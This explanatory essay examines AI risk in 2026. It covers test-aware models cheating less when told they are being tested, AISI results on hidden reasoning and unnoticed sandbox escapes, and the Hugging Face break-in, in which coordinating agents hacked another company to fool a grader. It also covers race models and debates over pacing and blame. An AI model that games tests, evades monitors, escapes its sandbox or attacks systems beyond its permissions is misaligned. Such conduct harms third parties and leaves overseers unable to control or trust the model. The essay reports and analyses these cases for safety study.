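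A small outside experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. One of the models was Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, cheating in 57% and 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had looked the most telling in earlier work, and calls the result very tentative. Across a wider set of tasks built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about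 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on a programming task from an ordinary benchmark that had flaws it could exploit. Peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, so its low rate on the tempting tasks may partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

If tests before release become less reliable, it matters more whether people can catch a system misbehaving while it is working. Developers often have a second AI review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked how well this works. In December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such checking possible are weakening, some faster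 than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can't directly reveal steps that the model doesn't write down.

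The institute's researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% leaves those out. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about

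0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all its runs there. The researchers used a version from before release with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Anthropic's 3.1% and the institute's 45% are compatible because Anthropic measured how often the model left the sandbox without being told to, while the institute measured how often it could leave unnoticed when told to. Together, the figures suggest that the newest models are less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 was but more able to do so unnoticed. People therefore depend more on that inclination staying low, which is hard to measure when models are aware of being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

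Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. They found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model.

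One accident at the institute looks a lot like the hospital example. Staff had misconfigured a test of hacking skill, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat in order to pass, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, though nobody had told it to attack them. AISI says this set off a security alert but caused no damage and leaked no information.

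Anthropic has become a little less confident too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, tentatively agrees with "low" for Mythos 5.2, though he says such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment might be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as developers make them larger.

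The 2026 results strongly support the claim that training can produce behaviour its developers did not want, but they give weaker support to the claim about power. The models mostly broke rules to finish a task or get a better score, which is very different from trying to take over a country. The hospital example shows how the first could lead to the second, but these tests do not show it happening.

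### Untestable claims, human metaphors and contrived tests

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and were critical of them. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. Many of the papers still included probabilities or dates, which made guesses look precise. One author, for example, concluded that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

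Nobody can test the final catastrophe in advance, but people can test whether training produces unintended behaviour and whether monitors catch it. Much of that evidence is newer than the papers in the review, which were collected in September 2024. The objection still has some merit, because a determined pessimist can take more frequent sandbox escapes as evidence that models are dangerous and less frequent ones as evidence that models have learned to recognise the test. Peralice's experiment shows one way to check the second explanation, which loses most of its support if a model behaves the same whether or not it is told about the test. Fable 5.1 came close to behaving the same in both cases, but Fable 5.2 did not.

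Bareis and colleagues also object to describing machines as if they were people. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". The criticism is fair for those papers, which offered little evidence that this could happen. Goertzel suspects that instrumental convergence seems convincing only because we imagine AI as a kind of human. We can test this by restating the argument without any words for feelings. In the case of the hospital's agent, the argument still works, because leaving the transfers out of the report gets a better score whether or not the agent feels anything.

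A different objection to the test results is that researchers set up the temptation, weaken the sandbox and sometimes tell the model to escape, so it is not surprising when some models do. The rates in these tests do not show how often the same thing happens in ordinary use. But a test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model recognises the test and behaves better. And some of the trouble in 2026 reached systems that were not part of any test. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its agents hacking other companies, and Meta disclosed one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry, though it called what they did there "benign". These cases show that such behaviour is not limited to what researchers set up,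 but we cannot calculate a rate from them without knowing how many agents ran without incident.

### Checkpoints before extinction

Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, power, money and politics that AI depends on. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their argument on that dependence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. They accept that a superintelligence could in theory wipe out humanity but consider it very unlikely.

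They say that one species has driven another to extinction in the past by competing with it for the same resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing the environment so much that it could not live there. They argue that none of these fits AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so it does not compete with us for them. It cannot hunt us unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres we build and how we power them.

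Before an AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres. Each step would take years and be hard to miss, so at each one people could see the danger growing and intervene. Until then, the four researchers expect a superintelligence to recognise that it needs us, much as we need the plants that make our oxygen, and to keep us alive.

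The physical part of this argument holds up as well as RAND's point about maintenance, and the essay was right that software would advance faster than robots. Its description of AI is more dated. It discusses models that were easily fooled and sometimes failed at basic reasoning about cause and effect, rather than agents that could break into another company's computers.

The bigger change is that people may get less warning. The checkpoints are useful only if people can see what the systems are doing, and the institute's results suggest this is getting harder. People would easily notice a new power station, but they might miss an agent hiding its activity inside a computer network. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is not sure people will get another warning as clear before it is too late, because later groups of agents could hide their actions better and companies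 could play down the problem.

The comparison with plants is also less reassuring than it seems, because we depend on plants completely and still decide where they grow and when to cut them down. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive but no reason to let them make the decisions. The comparison also supports part of the case for worry, since a system that protects humans because it needs them is already acting to preserve itself.

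Richards and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that extinction would take many steps and that people could stop at any of the early ones. It is harder to say whether people would stop, because building the next data centre or automating the next factory will usually be profitable, and a company that pauses may expect a rival to carry on.

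## The case that competition is the danger

A company that keeps developing AI because it expects its rivals to do the same can create danger even if its staff mean well and its model does exactly what they intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts were overlooking such dangers because they sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. They wanted analysts to consider structure as well, meaning the incentives and relationships that surround a technology. This includes asking whether a system lets private gain come at the public's expense, forces a trade-off between safety and performance, or makes competition look winner-take-all.

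Nuclear deterrence was one of the areas they had in mind. If AI made missile submarines much easier to find, a country that relies on its submarines to retaliate might fear losing them in a surprise attack and prepare to fire sooner. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a war, even if the tracking software worked perfectly and nobody had used it in an attack.

People who think structural risk is the greatest danger can accept that misuse and misalignment happen. They think competition makes both more likely, and that replacing the people in charge would change little because their successors would face the same pressure.

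### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

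c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works only with probability s. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

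ε × se/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding rivals or enmity increases the denominator, which lowers the safety level. A team with many rivals will probably lose if it is careful, so it risks little by being careless. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 4/5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

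One might expect teams to behave better if they knew more about each other, but in this model complete ignorance is the safest state. A team that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up. If every team knows every capability, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

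| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (a large μ). Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. It is also safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot.

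In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know much more. They can test each other's products, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, a small lead that everyone knows about is dangerous. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner, no government and no chance for teams to build trust. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

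### Two companies and a penalty

A simpler example shows why two companies might race when neither wants to. Each can pace itself or race. The numbers show how good the result is for each company, with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

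A promise to pace is not enough, because each company gains 1 by breaking it. Now suppose a regulator takes 1.5 from any company that races. Racing then brings 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 if the other company paces and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if it races. Pacing brings 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so it is better either way. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if the regulator enforces it on both companies. If only A faces the penalty, A paces, B races, and A gets 1, which is less than the 2 it gets without a rule. A company can therefore sincerely want a law for the whole industry and still refuse to slow down alone.

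The result depends on a company's payoff of 4 for racing alone. Suppose its AI might well destroy its maker too, so that racing alone brings only 2.5. A company that trusted its rival to pace would then do best by pacing as well, and neither would need the threat of a penalty. Each might still race for fear that the other would, but inspections could remove that fear. Executives who really expect a catastrophe should think they are in this second game, where agreement is much easier.

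### The companies ask for a brake

In 2026, people at rival AI companies began asking for limits that would apply to every company. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

On 28 July employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms, including Amodei's. Willison (2026) gives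 a later count of 1,324. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz defends preparing early because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate may find that they can't.

The letter fits the two-company example well, since people on several sides of a race asked an outsider to restrain them all. But the companies gave up nothing by signing it.

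Amodei asked for more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his view a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

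1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and check that everyone complies.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed about pacing and would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also responded favourably. In the race model, the problem with information comes from teams knowing each other's capabilities, and evaluators would not necessarily make this worse. An evaluator who reports on a company's precautions gives rivals a reason to believe that the company is keeping its promise.

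*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The law would also require evaluators inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

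He also announced that Anthropic was slowing down on its own. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

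In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. A 60 to 90 day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait throughout would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. These are middle values from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last estimate is slightly too low.

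On 8 December a California senator introduced a bill with limits of this kind. *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, describes two. The largest developers could use only a set share of their computing for frontier research, and they would have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. If California enforced them strictly enough, they would have the same effect as the penalty in the two-company example, at least for the companies the state can reach.

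### Objections from Washington

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). He argues in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that safety is the developers' job and that the fear of AI is "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

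The two-company example answers Sacks's question about permission. A company can pace without anyone's permission, but it gets a payoff of 1 if its rival races, so it needs the government to make a rule that binds the rival.

Sacks's other objection is about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. On 30 November he criticised a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the rules would also cover models trained with a hundredth as much computing. Richer companies could more easily afford to comply.

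This is a fair criticism of compulsory tests and paperwork, which cost a small firm a larger share of its income. It is a weaker criticism of a limit on how fast the leading firms can advance, which would give smaller firms a chance to catch up. A law can also exempt small firms. The California bill, for example, uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ but covers only developers that have also spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

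China is a harder problem because, as Rhodes observed, both the companies and the administration cite the race with China as a reason not to stop. An American law that China did not match would be like the penalty that falls only on A. Amodei largely accepts this. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A week later he said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which leaves time for a short slowdown but not a long one.

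Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would last, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the country is serious, negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but questions what a lead is worth. Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make that possible.

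### Reason or excuse

The most serious criticism of the structural view is that talk of a race excuses people who could stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish the banks, but evaluators invited in by a company have no such power.

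Amodei replies that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He says that when new recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He notes that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent.

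Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone is that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Suppose a company is three months ahead and pauses for six months. It ends up three months behind, and the most advanced AI in the world arrives at most three months later than it would have. That delay has some value, but the company has given up its lead to get it.

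The race model gives the critics some support. Suppose five teams are racing with e = 1 and μ = 2, and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. If one team drops out, the safety level rises from 2/5 to 2/4 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. But this version of the model assumes that all teams are equally careful. Anthropic's argument for staying in the race is much stronger if it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and weak otherwise.

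Better evidence could help show whether competition makes companies cut corners or is only an excuse. If competition is the cause, we would expect companies to test their models for longer when they are far ahead than when a rival is close. Outside evaluators could check this by comparing how long each company spent on testing with how far ahead it was at the time.

Companies' reactions to binding rules would also help show whether competition is what keeps them from slowing down. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should support an enforceable limit that applies to all of them, even if it is expensive. If the company praises slower development in general but lobbies against every specific limit, the race looks more like an excuse. One refusal would prove little, since the company could honestly object that a bill is badly drafted or leaves out an important competitor.

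Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of what happens when one company slows down alone. If rivals use the time to take its customers and pull ahead, the competitive pressure is real. If they wait too, or if Anthropic loses nothing, companies have more freedom to slow down than they admit. Amodei's own account already suggests they do, since he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and according to Karpf it was winning anyway. But if Lifland is right that the delay slows dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it can't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

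## Can a harm be blamed on people or on AI?

Some people blame the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face on the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Others blame careless staff, or the AI agents that carried it out. Most of them accept the same basic facts, so the case helps show what people disagree about when they blame a harm on humans or on AI.

### The break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each exercise, an agent was told to break into a piece of software using only one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in closed environments without internet access.

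METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

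The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Many agents had worked out the right answer but had read that the scoring program might check how they got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

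The known damage was small. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data. The public broadcaster KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using such message boards since May and were breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about the incident, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and removed some about how it had trained and used the main model.

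The three investigators had six days on site and could not question that model, which was unreleased and accounted for about 95% of the agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%, to review some 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment and praised the staff's cooperation. But outsiders have examined the agents' conduct much more closely than OpenAI's, and the public depends largely on the company's own account of what it did.

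### The argument over "rogue" agents

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI. She says basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the break-in. In her view, talk of agents going rogue lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look unstoppable.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also blames OpenAI's "sloppiness". He argues that ExploitGym exists to test whether AI can get around restrictions and hack into servers, so nobody should be surprised when a model does so. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had been warned about a "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly unsurprised when one happened. Melanie Mitchell also blames the people who failed to make the test safe. Oli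 Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, says that people relaxed the controls and then underestimated how well the model would find an unexpected way to succeed. He is wary of the word "rogue" because it suggests motives for which there is no evidence.

In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but finds the conclusion deeply misleading. He compares the agents to a machine in a well-known thought experiment. Its only goal is to make paperclips, and it destroys everything people value to make more. The machine never rebels or adopts a goal of its own. If an AI has "not gone rogue" as long as it pursues the goal people gave it, then the paperclip machine hasn't gone rogue either, and the phrase should reassure nobody. People who worry about misaligned goals had predicted this kind of behaviour, in which a system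 pursues its task by means its owners never wanted.

Häggström has the stronger argument. Each agent had permission to hack only one piece of software, and only through one flaw, so the purpose of ExploitGym explains less than Newport suggests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means malice.

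Some critics object to the language more than to the facts. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from an earlier holiday, which nobody would call escaping containment. She argues that human-sounding words hide the flaws that people designed into these systems, and she quotes Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The guidance is useful for journalists, but the comparison does not make the agents any safer, and any agent that can get past a safeguard is still a reason to strengthen it.

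In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue, like the philosophers Müller and Cannon, that a truly general intelligence would question an instruction that had become absurd. They say today's models cannot do this, so what looks like rebellion is a limit of the models' intelligence. This may describe the agents well, as some of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised and then carried on. But a system that is excellent at breaking into computers and poor at noticing when it should stop is dangerous, whether or not we call its intelligence general.

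We can describe the break-in without the disputed word. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI failed to stop them. The two sides mostly differ over which of these facts they emphasise.

### Two tests for a cause

Lawyers often decide whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. We can ask this about both the staff and the AI.

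The break-in probably would not have happened if the staff had taken ordinary care. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service, and the company opened a security investigation. The people leading it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the service, the hacking tests resumed with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. If the investigators had known what the first team saw, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off.

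Outside experts name other precautions. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks monitoring each agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and he inferred from a company post that OpenAI had not been doing it. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have physically cut the test off from the rest of the world, though he admits he doesn't know the details of the set-up. The public evidence therefore doesn't fully support Khlaaf's "perfectly", but her main claim is very likely right.

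The incident also probably wouldn't have happened with a less capable or differently disposed system. Saxe says companies have run tests of this kind for years, and that the models are what changed. Weaker models could have been just as likely to try to cheat but unable to get into another company's servers. Häggström adds that the earliest similar incident Anthropic had disclosed by then was from April 2026, which fits the idea that models had only recently become capable enough.

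The agents' disposition mattered too. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An equally skilled agent that reported "I can't do this as instructed" would have had no reason to attack anyone. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in.

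People also gave the agents this disposition, since OpenAI found that it had reinforced complicated forms of cheating during training. But nobody at OpenAI chose that result. The company measured the pattern afterwards, with monitoring tools it had improved using what it learned from the break-in. Ordinary care could have kept the agents contained, but it might not have revealed what training had done to them. The break-in was a case of both negligence and misalignment.

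If two things are each necessary for a harm, it makes no sense to divide the harm between them like a bill. Suppose that the chance of a break-in during a test is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Agents that persist at any cost | Agents that stop when stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **Careless staff** | 40% | 2% |
| **Careful staff** | 2% | 0.1% |

A company in the top left corner can cut its risk from 40% to 2% by being careful:

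(40 − 2) ÷ 40 = 95%

It can achieve the same reduction by using agents that stop. Carelessness and the agents' disposition therefore each account for 95% of the risk. These shares add up to 190%, rather than 100%, because most of these break-ins need both faults, so fixing either one prevents them.

In a well-known medical example, children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can suffer severe brain damage from a substance in ordinary food. The substance is harmless to people without the gene, and children with the disorder who follow a special diet from birth suffer little harm. Since the damage depends on both the gene and the diet, it would be pointless to ask whether it is 60% or 70% genetic.

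James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, similarly answered "Both" when asked in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* whether the concern was the technology or the people overseeing it. The technical problem is that nobody can guarantee that a model will act as people want, and the social problem is who gets to decide what people want.

Competition could be a third cause. If the Financial Times is right that OpenAI was hurrying to catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI might have trained its models differently or tested them more slowly without a rival. This is harder to check, because there is no frontier company without rivals to compare OpenAI with.

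The test of necessity finds too many causes, so we can't use it to decide whom to blame. The break-in also would not have happened without electricity, or without Hugging Face. What caused a harm, who is responsible for it and what would prevent the next one are separate questions, but the slogan that people are the danger, not AI, treats them as one. Suppose a father leaves a bottle of pills open and his toddler swallows some and falls ill. The pills caused the illness, the father is responsible, and the best way to protect other children may be for the manufacturer to fit a safer cap.

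### How MIT's catalogue assigns causes

The largest attempt to sort AI risks by cause is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. They label each risk by who or what causes it, whether the result is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the AI is released. Under the definitions in MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a risk counts as "human" if it is due to people's decisions or actions, and as "AI" if it is due to an AI system's. It counts as intentional if the result is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

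The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* gives a breakdown by all three labels. Adding up its three timing categories (before release, after release, and other) gives these shares, which total slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 11% | 6% | 40% |
| AI | 9% | 21% | 12% | 42% |
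| Other or ambiguous | 2% | 5% | 12% | 19% |

Humans and AI come out almost level. The entries about people mostly describe deliberate harm, while those about AI more often describe accidents.

These are percentages of entries in the literature, so they don't measure how likely or serious a risk is. A far-fetched danger can produce ten entries if ten frameworks mention it, while a common one produces a single entry if only one framework does. The shares also depend on which documents the team includes. MIT Sloan reported an earlier count in which AI caused 51% of the risks and humans 34%. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes how nine new frameworks added about 200 entries at once, more than a tenth of the total.

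The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to label because it resulted from both actions by AI systems and a human decision to restart the tests. Whoever labelled it would have to choose one of these causes or "other". That is reasonable for a catalogue, which has to file each entry somewhere, but it means the database cannot show whether people or AI are the greater danger.

### Whether technology is neutral

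Some people always blame humans because they think technology is neutral, and good or bad only in how it is used. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in a 2014 essay whose title borrows a slogan from the American gun lobby. He argues that only people have values, and that nobody can find a value in an object by examining it. If we say a bridge contains the values of the people who made it, he argues, we have to include the designer, the officials who approved it, the banks that paid for it and so on, until the claim means very little. He thinks it is better to look at the decisions those people made.

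The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is a tomato-picking machine that University of California researchers developed. It was so expensive that it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner does not think anyone plotted this. The machine favoured big farms whatever its owners intended, so studying only their intentions would not have revealed its main effect.

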